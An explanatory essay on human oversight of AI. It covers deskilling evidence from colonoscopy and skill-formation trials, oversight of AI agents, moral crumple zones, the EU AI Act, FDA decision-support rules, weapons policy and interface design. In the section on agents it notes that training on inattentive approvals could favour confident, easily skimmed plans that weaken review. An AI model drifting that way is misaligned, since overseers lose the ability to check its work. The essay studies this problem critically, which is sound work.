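The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this problem an irony of automation in 1983, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recount in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. The more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skill and grasp of the situation decline, so the operator is least prepared when an intervention matters most. Automation takes over the routine cases that operators used to practise on and leaves them the hardest ones.

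Expert recognition depends heavily on routine cases. The fire commander who ordered his men off a spongy roof could tell it was unsafe because he had walked on many sound roofs. A commander called only to dangerous roofs would have nothing to compare them with. How serious the problem is depends on how fast a skill fades without practice and how much practice remains, and Bainbridge's argument alone doesn't establish either.

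Deskilling occurs when people lose their unaided skill by relying on a system. A trainee who has always worked with the system may never acquire that skill in the first place. A doctor may also adopt the system's errors, as physicians did in Vinas and colleagues' experiments when they kept believing useless labels.

Each of these harms needs a different test. To detect deskilling, a hospital can test the same doctors unaided before and after they have used the program. To find out whether trainees are failing to acquire a skill, it has to compare them with others who trained without the program. If doctors learn the program's errors, their overall accuracy may not change, so the hospital has to look separately at the cases the program gets wrong.

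### Colonoscopies in Poland

The best-known evidence of deskilling in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some AI programs mark suspicious growths on the screen while the doctor works. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a program in late 2021. As part of a randomised trial, the program then switched on automatically on some days and off on others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the program was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

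| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by six percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. The 19 doctors had 28 years' experience on average, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The trial randomised days with and without AI, but the main comparison is between two periods, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the decline. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and the busier doctors may have hurried. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel. Zhou (2025),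 in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important gap and adds that it is unclear whether all the later patients without AI had been randomly assigned to that group.

The later patients were also slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, who have adenomas more often. The fall remained after adjusting for age and sex. However, the researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients were having a colonoscopy, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

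Chance may also have contributed. The centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls, which would happen if their earlier rates had been partly luck. The detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent among the five female doctors but only from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent among the 14 male doctors, so the five women account for roughly two-thirds of the overall fall.

The results with AI in the table are consistent with two explanations. The doctors may have become worse at finding adenomas, and the program may have made up for part of the loss. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered the detection rates both with and without AI.

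Even if the program caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have got used to its marks and searched less hard on days without them. Budzyń and colleagues argue that ordinary changes in skill are unlikely to explain the result, because such experienced doctors' skills would hardly change in a few months. But this also makes it less likely that the program eroded those skills so quickly.

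Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on, and another in which doctors reading mammograms did worse when they expected AI support. If doctors have got into the habit of searching less, they could probably correct that faster than they could relearn a skill, but their patients would be no better off in the meantime.

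It is also uncertain how much the missed adenomas mattered. The doctors found an average of 0.062 advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per colonoscopy before the program arrived and 0.063 afterwards. They found six cancers before and eight afterwards.

### Later studies of colonoscopy

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026), a Norwegian study, reported no deskilling. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted how often the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of 5 millimetres or more.

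| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found significantly more with AI. After the program was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from its rate at the start.

This does not rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes both a fall to about 23 per cent and a rise to about 31 per cent. The program had not helped them either, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked it and used it poorly. Doctors who ignore a program are unlikely to come to depend on it. The less experienced doctors gained many months of practice during the study, which could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

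The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using the program. This fits the idea that the Polish doctors were searching less hard. But the effect would still last for as long as a hospital kept using the program.

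A longer study also found no decline. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Taishi Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors for three years and analysed 4,712 colonoscopies with and without AI. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that doctors who had previously found adenomas in at least 25 per cent of patients continued to improve when working without AI, while the others showed no significant change.

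The better doctors may have learned from the program, but they could also have improved over three years without it. The study was not randomised, and the doctors performed both kinds of colonoscopy throughout. *Reply to Henry and East* acknowledges that this makes it hard to separate the program's direct effect from any skill the doctors gained by using it.

So far, no later study has confirmed the Polish result or been strong enough to refute it. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this kind of evidence a signal, meaning it comes from a single study or from a design in which other factors could have distorted the results.

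### Learning with an AI assistant

The Polish doctors had learned to find adenomas long before they had AI, whereas Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people who use AI while they are still learning. In their randomised trial for the AI company Anthropic, 52 software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. In a later quiz taken without AI, the engineers who had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that the difference was 0.74 standard deviations and that the assistant did not save a significant amount of time.

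The researchers also examined screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant. Those who engaged with the material, for example by asking for explanations, tended to retain what they had learned. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that the lowest scores came from people who delegated the work to the AI. But the engineers chose how to use the assistant, so those who were keener to learn may have asked more questions and would perhaps have scored higher anyway.

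Other trials have had mixed results, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*:

- Liu and colleagues (2026) ran trials with 1,222 participants in total. AI help improved their immediate performance but lowered their later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.
- Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite overall effect with 211 participants. Access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had used the assistant to explain concepts gained most. Those who had used it to generate text lost their gains when they could no longer use it.
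- Yizhou Fan and colleagues (2025) found that ChatGPT improved the essays of 117 participants but made no detectable difference to how much they learned.

In these trials too, people chose what to ask for. An experiment with logic puzzles came closer to controlling how much people used AI, by making help cheap for some participants and expensive for others. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people with cheap help asked for it more often. Between the first phase and the last, the average reward rate rose by 1.95 for people without AI, 1.66 for those with expensive help and 1.32 for those with cheap help. This order is consistent with reliance on AI impeding learning, but the difference between cheap help and no AI could easily be due to chance (one-sided p < 0.10).

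People therefore probably learn less when an AI gives them the answer than when it explains something. This is a concern for medical training, because a program that marks a polyp gives the trainee the answer. Still, learning a programming library in one sitting is very different from learning to recognise disease over several years, and the less experienced doctors in Norway did not detect fewer polyps than before.

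### Overseeing AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files or sending messages, and ask the user to approve some of those steps. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent generates more material than its user can read, and it asks for approval so often that the user stops paying attention. The user also gets less practice at the work, and so becomes less able to judge whether the agent is doing it well.

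Careless approval could also make later agents harder to oversee. Developers often train and evaluate systems on users' reactions. If tired users approve any plan that sounds confident, training may favour confident plans that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even less likely.

Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Developers have also described supervising agents as stultifying.

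These findings indicate that people often oversee agents superficially, but not that they have become less able to do it well. A developer who skims an agent's plan today might check the next one properly if it seemed important. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They call this initial evidence, and it may only mean that writing with help takes less effort. None of the studies they describe tests people's unaided ability before and after months of overseeing agents. Mitchell and colleagues infer the long-term decline from research on other kinds of automation and AI use, and present the effect on training as a possibility.

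They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for its user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that its user must follow and authorise as they happen. They also think that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Both points are good reasons to expect that overseeing agents will remain difficult. But a task can be difficult without making people worse at it, so neither point shows that people's skill declines. A company deciding whether to rely on its staff's approvals may not need to settle this, because inattentive approval offers little protection even if the staff have lost no skill.

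### Skills that can safely lapse

People can also learn from working with a system. Grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's chess concepts from examples, and participants in Contractor and Reyes' trial did better unaided after using the assistant. A system might therefore improve some skills while others decline.

Some skills may not be worth keeping. A laboratory technician who uses an automatic cell counter may become slower at counting blood cells by eye. This does little harm if the machine is nearly always available, its failures are obvious, and a few colleagues can still count by hand. Requiring every technician to stay in practice would take time they could spend on more useful work.

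The same reasoning could apply to colonoscopy. If a hospital used AI for every patient, the doctors' detection rate without AI would matter less than their rate with it. In Poland, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, compared with 28.4 per cent before AI was introduced. The fall was not statistically significant after adjustment for differences among patients and among doctors, so it is unclear whether AI made patients better or worse off.

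However, a skill can't safely lapse if it is the reason for keeping a person in the loop. Suppose a program is right in 90 per cent of cases, and a doctor who reviews its answers corrects 40 per cent of the wrong ones but wrongly changes 3 per cent of the right ones. Their joint accuracy is 91.3 per cent. If after some years she corrects only 20 per cent of the wrong answers and wrongly changes as many right ones as before, joint accuracy falls to 89.3 per cent, which is worse than the program alone. Monitoring only the program's accuracy would not reveal this decline, because that accuracy has not changed.

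### Measuring the effects of repeated use

Most trials of AI assistance can't detect such a decline. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials, only 51 of which dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they use a system repeatedly. The paper proposes measuring four effects. Suppose a hospital tests the accuracy of four groups of similar doctors after six months.

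| Doctors' use of AI | Accuracy at six months |
|---|---|
| Never | 80% |
| For the first time today | 86% |
| Throughout | 83% |
| Throughout, but not today | 76% |

The immediate effect of AI is the change when doctors who have never used it before work with it, here a gain of six percentage points (86 − 80). The habituation effect is the change from repeated use, a loss of three points (83 − 86). Their sum is the global effect, a gain of three points (83 − 80). The skilling effect is the change in unaided work after earlier use, here a loss of four points (76 − 80), or deskilling.

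A trial that compared only doctors who always had AI with doctors who never had it would show the three-point gain but not the deskilling. Many trials instead decide at random, for each patient, whether the doctor sees the AI's advice. The same doctors work both with and without it, so their unaided decisions may already reflect their use of AI. If occasional use changed the doctors in this example as much as constant use, such a trial would compare 83 with 76 per cent and measure a gain of seven points, more than twice the true gain.

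Trials of colonoscopy found that AI improved detection, but Budzyń and colleagues suspect that part of the difference arose because doctors who were used to AI did worse without it. Zhou points out that this is hard to establish without checking whether the doctors working without AI in each trial had used it before.

To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi would randomly assign some doctors to use AI throughout and some never to use it. Of the rest, some would start using it at different times and others would stop at different times. The main drawback is that the trial needs many doctors, since each group must be large enough to give a reliable result. The method also assumes that doctors do not influence one another and that the program stays the same during the trial, although hospitals often update their software.

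The skilling effect, as defined, concerns the moment when a doctor loses access to the AI. Researchers would have to keep testing those doctors over the following weeks to find out whether and how quickly their performance recovers. A quick recovery would suggest that they had been searching less hard, while a slow one would suggest that they had lost some skill. These tests would also help show whether the Polish and Norwegian studies really disagree.

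A doctor whose role is to catch the program's errors also needs to be tested while using it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in a system's output and counting how many the reviewer catches. This is more informative than counting how often the reviewer disagrees with the system, which is as hard to interpret as the fall in the radiologists' rejections. Mitchell and colleagues warn, however, that employers could use such monitoring to evaluate staff. The planted errors would also have to resemble the system's real ones, because a doctor who notices an absurd recommendation may still accept a plausible but wrong one.

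## Responsibility and the law on human oversight

Tests like these might show that a hospital's doctors no longer improve on the program they review. The hospital might still require a doctor's approval because of the fourth premise of the argument for a human in the loop, that someone must answer for the decision.

### What the person has to be able to do

According to the argument from responsibility, a decision that can seriously harm someone should come from somebody who can justify it, hear an objection and change their mind, and answer for any harm, for example by paying compensation or losing a licence. A program cannot fully do any of these things. A language model can produce reasons for its recommendation, but these may not be what led to it, and nobody can punish the model or make it pay compensation. On this view, a person must therefore make the decision.

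The last step does not quite follow. Someone should answer for the decision, but that person does not have to be the one who approves each case, and approving a case does not by itself enable anyone to answer for it.

Suppose a reviewer at a benefits office has ten seconds per case and sees only the program's recommendation to pay or refuse. If a claimant asks why the office refused, the reviewer can only reply that the program recommended it. She cannot hear the claimant's objection before she decides, and she has no time to hear it afterwards. Her employer can discipline her for a mistake she could not have known about or prevented, but people normally don't deserve blame for such mistakes.

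The threat of blame would not help her decide better either. If the program is right in 95 per cent of cases and she overrules 20 in every 1,000 at random, she will on average spoil 19 right decisions and correct one wrong one. She would serve claimants best by approving all the program's decisions, but then the office would make the same decisions without her.

A doctor who has examined a patient has her own reasons for a decision, and the patient can question her about them. Responsibility may also make her check the program more carefully. In a 2000 experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, people who had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance showed less automation bias. But responsibility can only help if the person has something to check the program against.

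Different people can also take on the three tasks. A hospital's managers can justify using the program by pointing to its test results, a senior doctor with the full records can hear objections, and the hospital or the manufacturer can pay compensation. *AI under supervision* (2024), from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society, describes two scandals which suggest that hearing objections deserves particular attention. Finance software wrongly indicated that British post office managers had committed embezzlement and false accounting, which led to more than 900 convictions. The Dutch tax authorities used an AI system to look for welfare fraud and wrongly told over 20,000 parents to repay childcare benefits. People were involved in both, including the prosecutors and judges in the British cases, but the victims needed someone who would seriously consider that the software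 might be wrong.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can protect the system, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the nearest person, who had little control, and the reputation of the technology and its makers survives.

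One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it only showed that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation, partly because of what the control panel showed them, and mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling.

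Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots, who suddenly had to take over, stalled the plane. Elish points out that automation had left pilots with less practice at flying by hand. This is Bainbridge's irony again, but here the person whose skill has faded also takes the blame.

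The idea of a moral crumple zone does not excuse every operator, because limited control is still some control. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the woman supervising the car later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators found that Uber had done too little to oversee its drivers and keep them from becoming complacent. They also found that the woman had been looking at her phone and would probably have had time to react if she had been watching the road. She and the company could reasonably share the responsibility. The benefits reviewer is a clearer example of a moral crumple zone, because she could give the work her full attention and still not know which recommendations were wrong.

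### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that laws often create this position. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people to do things the evidence suggests they cannot do, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, quote his description of this as "an uninterrogated assumption". Green also argues that the policies can do harm, because an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm on the grounds that a person will supposedly catch its errors, and can then blame that person for the errors that get through.

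Wilson and colleagues call it "humanwashing" when mentions of a human in the loop make a system sound safer than it is. They see a legal incentive for it in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people extra rights when a decision is based solely on automated processing. These include the rights to have a person intervene and to contest the decision. An organisation might avoid having to provide these rights by having someone approve each decision without really considering it. A proposed EU directive on liability for AI, since withdrawn, would have created a similar incentive by excluding systems in which a human played a role.

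The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even if the lender formally makes the final choice. A token human approval may therefore not be enough to avoid the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, though a claimant would still have to find out how much the lender relied on the score.

Defenders of human oversight can reply that Green's evidence counts against bad oversight, and that the law can set a higher standard. The Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society calls for overseers with specific qualifications and real opportunities to intervene. A law can require an employer to give its reviewers authority, time and training.

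Authority is the easiest of these to provide, since an employer can grant it. Giving reviewers enough time costs money. An office with 1,000 cases a day needs less than three hours of work to give each one ten seconds, but 167 hours, or about 21 full-time reviewers, to give each one ten minutes. Their pay could use up most of what the office saves with the program. Training may not be enough, since the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study still misused an AI program's estimates after an introduction to it.

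Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that its staff can do the oversight it plans to rely on, before the public reviews and approves the plan. He does not conclude that agencies should remove the people and change nothing else. Defenders who want effective oversight have little reason to object to the demand for evidence. That requirement would also have stopped the benefits office, which could never have shown that a reviewer can spot errors in ten seconds.

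### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to the defenders' position than to Green's. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The person in charge of it must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

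- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of the possibility of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or bring it safely to a halt with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 also requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

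The benefits reviewer would easily meet some of these requirements. She can refuse to follow a recommendation, and her employer can give her a stop button and a leaflet about automation bias. But she could hardly monitor the system for anomalies, because she never learns how any case turns out. On a reasonable reading, her employer would therefore be breaking the law. However, the Act sets no minimum time per case and no share of errors that overseers must catch, and Wilson and colleagues note that the legal meaning of effective oversight is not yet clear. A regulator or a court will have to decide how much oversight is enough.

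The mention of automation bias is unusual for a law and shows that its drafters knew of the problem. But the law only requires that overseers can stay aware of the bias. Apart from the small experiment in which a warning helped students, there is little evidence that awareness protects people from it. A provider could do more by designing the interface so that people form their own view of a case.

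A human on the loop may be enough to satisfy Article 14, which does not generally require a human in the loop. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities. Article 86 is closer to the argument from responsibility. It lets people affected by certain high-risk decisions demand an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, whether or not anyone reviewed the case beforehand.

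None of the duties on high-risk systems apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits and the triage of emergency patients. It moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

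### Medical software in the United States

Human review matters in US law for a different reason. It helps decide how much software the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should regulate. A 2016 law exempts some decision support software from the rules on medical devices. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a nonbinding guidance document issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the exemption.

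Software must meet four criteria to be exempt. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as an electrocardiogram. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and single test results. It must support a health professional's judgment, not replace or direct it. It must let the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. Software that fails any of these criteria is a device. A hospital may still use it, but it is generally subject to FDA oversight.

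For the fourth criterion, the agency recommends that developers state the software's purpose and intended patients, list the information it needs, and describe in plain language how it works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in clinical studies. The output should also include anything unusual about the particular patient's data, such as a missing test result.

A doctor in a hurry cannot review all this, so the FDA holds that software for urgent decisions fails the criterion. The National Law Review explains that the agency used to consider urgency mainly under the third criterion and now considers it mostly under the fourth. In one of the FDA's examples, a program estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The agency does not intend to regulate this program, but it would regulate one that predicted the risk for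 the next 24 hours.

On a neonatal ward, a program that used a nurse's occasional temperature readings could meet the first criterion, but one that analysed a continuous heart-rate signal could not. Either would probably fail the fourth if it warned of an infection that needed treatment within hours. The programs that read X-rays or mark polyps are devices because they analyse images, no matter how easily a doctor can check them.

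The FDA's rule has the advantage that when doctors have no time to review the software's advice, the agency examines the software instead of trusting doctors to catch its errors. But the agency links automation bias mainly to urgency, and cites only a 2004 conference paper for this. Doctors also accepted wrong advice about mammograms and heart sounds in experiments with no emergency.

Another weakness is that a doctor can understand the basis of a recommendation without being able to tell whether it is right. A doctor who knows a program's average accuracy in clinical studies still can't tell whether it is right about a particular patient. The fourth criterion also concerns only the software's intended use, so a hospital could take an exempt program meant for unhurried decisions and give its doctors ten seconds for each recommendation.

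### Weapons

The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which took effect on 25 January 2023. It requires the department to design these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

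The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve every target. According to the definitions in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), a semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human input, even if its operator can override it. The human judgment might therefore consist of deciding where and when to switch the weapon on.

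The Arms Control Association points out that the 2023 directive, like the original, does not specify what level of judgment is "appropriate." According to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, the department left the phrase unchanged, and it has been central to the US position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The vagueness is useful because a ship under missile attack may have no time for the deliberation that a planned air strike allows. But it also leaves no way to tell whether an officer who approves targets every ten seconds is exercising enough judgment.

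The Department of Defense directive is clearer about who must take care. It requires those who authorise or direct the use of a weapon, as well as those who operate it, to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war. This could prevent a moral crumple zone, provided that investigators of a mistaken strike look beyond the operator to the commander who decided how the unit would use the weapon.

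Decision support can fall outside these rules because the directive applies only to weapons. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes military programs that process intelligence or recommend targets from those that control weapons, and reports concerns that the former may worsen automation bias and weaken people's control over the use of force. If a program at a headquarters recommends a building as a target and an officer then orders an ordinary air strike on it, the officer relies on the program much as a radiologist does, but the directive arguably does not apply to the program.

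A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 could bring a major change in policy on autonomous weapons, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War (the defence secretary) 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. A newer version may therefore have replaced the 2023 wording.

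The US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says the doctrine anticipates a move from humans in the loop to AI that starts actions while humans monitor it. According to the report, the doctrine states that the speed of future warfare may make fully autonomous systems necessary, but acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official did not say how much time that person has for each decision, or what information they have beyond what the system provides.

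## How to design decision support around the person's own judgement

A person who reviews a system's output can add to it only if the design gives them something to recognise. For example, a radiologist may see a faint patch on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The patch may be a small cancer or two overlapping layers of normal tissue, and she has to decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. A program could help her in several ways, which differ in what she sees first and how much of the recognising she does herself.

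### A recommendation for approval

In the most common design, the program shows its answer, for example "recall" with a circle around the patch, as soon as she opens the scan. She then has to recognise whether that answer is wrong. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) calls this backward reasoning, because she starts from a conclusion and checks it against the image. In forward reasoning, she would start from the image and use her expertise to reach a conclusion.

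The experiments that pooled people's results with and without AI mostly used this design, and the person and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Developers have tried to improve the design by adding information about the program. According to Zhang and colleagues, explanations of the program's answers have given mixed results and can lead even experts to trust it blindly. Showing the program's confidence has worked better, but only if the confidence is well calibrated. Even then, a radiologist who sees "60 per cent" beside the circle learns how far to trust the program but gets no help in seeing what the patch is. Sokol and colleagues think "decision support" is a misnomer for such systems, because their ready-made conclusions compete with the doctor's own judgement.

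### Judging first

A simple change is to hide the program's answer until the radiologist has found the patch, decided what it is and recorded her answer. This is one of several methods called cognitive forcing, which make people think before they can accept a recommendation. Others make the user wait before seeing the recommendation or moving to the next case. Zhang and colleagues report that these methods reduce over-reliance but that users dislike them. The methods also leave people without support while they form their first opinion, when they may need it most.

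Judging first ensures that the radiologist has examined the scan, but it doesn't help her decide whether to trust her own reading or the program's when they differ. In the heart-sound experiment, people who had answered first still adopted wrong recommendations.

The method also gives the hospital a record of her unaided judgement on every scan, which is useful even if she does not resist bad advice. By comparing this record with later biopsies, the hospital can see whether her skill is declining and how often the program leads her to change a right answer. A sudden rise in disagreements between her and the program would also suggest that the program had developed a fault.

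A stricter version hides the program's answer from the readers altogether. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was above a set limit, the scan went to a conference of radiologists, even if neither reader had picked it out. Adding this third reading gave better results than the conventional method. The AI's result could not sway the two readers, but it can still influence the conference. If neither reader had picked out the faint patch, the radiologists there can work out that the program did. The arrangement also saves no reading time, because two people still read every scan.

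### Help with the work before the decision

A program can also help with a difficult step and leave the conclusion to the person. Pathologists, for example, have trouble finding small tumours in very large images. Zhang and colleagues describe a system by Lindvall and colleagues that takes the pathologist to each region that might contain a tumour, without revealing whether it classified the region as one. Its designers set it to miss as few tumours as possible, even though this causes more false alarms. A pathologist who finds nothing in the suggested regions can therefore be fairly sure that the rest of the image is clear.

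On the mammogram, such a program would mark the faint patch and perhaps five harmless places. The radiologist would still have to recognise what each one was, but she would get less practice at searching and would be likely to miss a cancer outside the marked places.

Zhang and colleagues tested a different kind of help with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. When a flight can't reach its destination, the pilots have to choose another airport, which is called a diversion. All the pilots had a tablet with a table of nearby airports, showing the runways, the weather, the flying time and the fuel that would be left. There were four versions, each used by eight pilots:

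- The basic version had only the table, which pilots opened when an emergency occurred.
- The second version also recommended up to three airports in an emergency.
- The third made no recommendations but ran throughout the flight and highlighted possible problems, such as a wet runway, so that pilots could have a plan ready.
- The fourth showed highlights during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

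Each pilot dealt with an engine failure, a passenger's heart attack and a power cut that closed Hamburg airport. For the closure, the program's top recommendation was Hanover, which is close to Hamburg and has good ground connections. But many other flights to Hamburg would also divert to Hanover, and the program did not consider traffic. The researchers had told the pilots that the program considered only what was in the table. They then counted how many pilots chose Hanover without thinking about traffic.

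| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Average time saved after the engine failure |
|---|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 | – |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Highlights throughout | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Highlights, then recommendations | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

Recommendations seem to have narrowed the pilots' thinking. Only two of the pilots who received recommendations avoided Hanover because of traffic, and both had ignored the recommendations and looked for options themselves. The evidence that highlights prevent this is much weaker, because with groups of eight, chance alone would produce a gap as large as six against three about one time in six. The pilots who had no AI made the fewest mistakes of this kind.

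Highlights could also mislead. The program marked slightly wet runways, including Berlin's, in red. Many pilots considered these runways harmless but found the red hard to ignore, and one said the red was why he had looked at Hanover.

Pilots given only recommendations decided no faster than those given only highlights, because they had to check the recommendations. After the heart attack, pilots who had both decided 82 seconds sooner on average than those who had only recommendations, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Many of the pilots with both had already settled on Casablanca as the place to go in an emergency, and the recommendation matched their choice. This resembles Klein's account of experts, who have a workable action in mind as soon as they recognise the situation. But their preparation was of little use when Hamburg closed, because they had planned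 for an emergency that required a quick landing.

Each pilot flew alone, whereas an airliner normally has two pilots who can check each other, so the mistakes may be less common in practice. Thirty of the 32 pilots valued the quick overview of information most, and even the basic version provided that. A similar display for the radiologist might put the woman's earlier mammograms and medical history beside the new scan. The radiologist could then see whether the patch was there two years ago, and would have to judge for herself what any change meant.

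### Evidence for and against

The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed evaluative AI, in which the program gives evidence for and against the options a person is considering but does not choose among them. Suppose the radiologist thinks the patch is overlapping tissue. The program might show that the patch appears in only one of the two views of the breast, which supports her, and that its edge is spiky, which suggests cancer. She would then decide which matters more.

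This fits the way experts work, since it starts from the explanation they already have in mind. But a program that assesses only the radiologist's own ideas will not help her think of one she has missed, as the commander at the overpass missed the rope. If the program adds its own ideas whenever the evidence seems strong, it begins to resemble one that makes recommendations.

In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied how separate pieces of information from a program affect a doctor's thinking. They call these pieces reasoning cues, a term that also covers recommendations. They built eight kinds for treating sepsis in intensive care. The program finds the 100 past patients most similar to the current one. It uses their records to work out, for example, what is unusual about the current patient, how often doctors chose each treatment, and whether patients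 did better with one treatment than another.

The researchers asked 25 doctors in advanced specialist training to think aloud about four difficult patients. The doctors had the program's help with three of the patients. Just mentioning a treatment made doctors more likely to consider it. For one patient, 12 of the 19 doctors who saw a mention of diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid, considered giving them, and nine did. Of the six doctors who had no AI, one considered them. For another patient, the program listed a history of heart valve disease as unusual. Four of the five doctors who saw this looked for further signs of heart trouble, found little, and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid. Listing the ways a patient was typical had no visible effect.

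The study did not measure whether the decisions were good, so we don't know whether the nine doctors who gave diuretics were right. Some of the cues could also mislead in the same way as the records of pneumonia patients with asthma. For two patients, the program's figures favoured giving neither fluids nor drugs to raise blood pressure, and many doctors disagreed. Earlier patients who went without these treatments may have done better because they were less ill to begin with.

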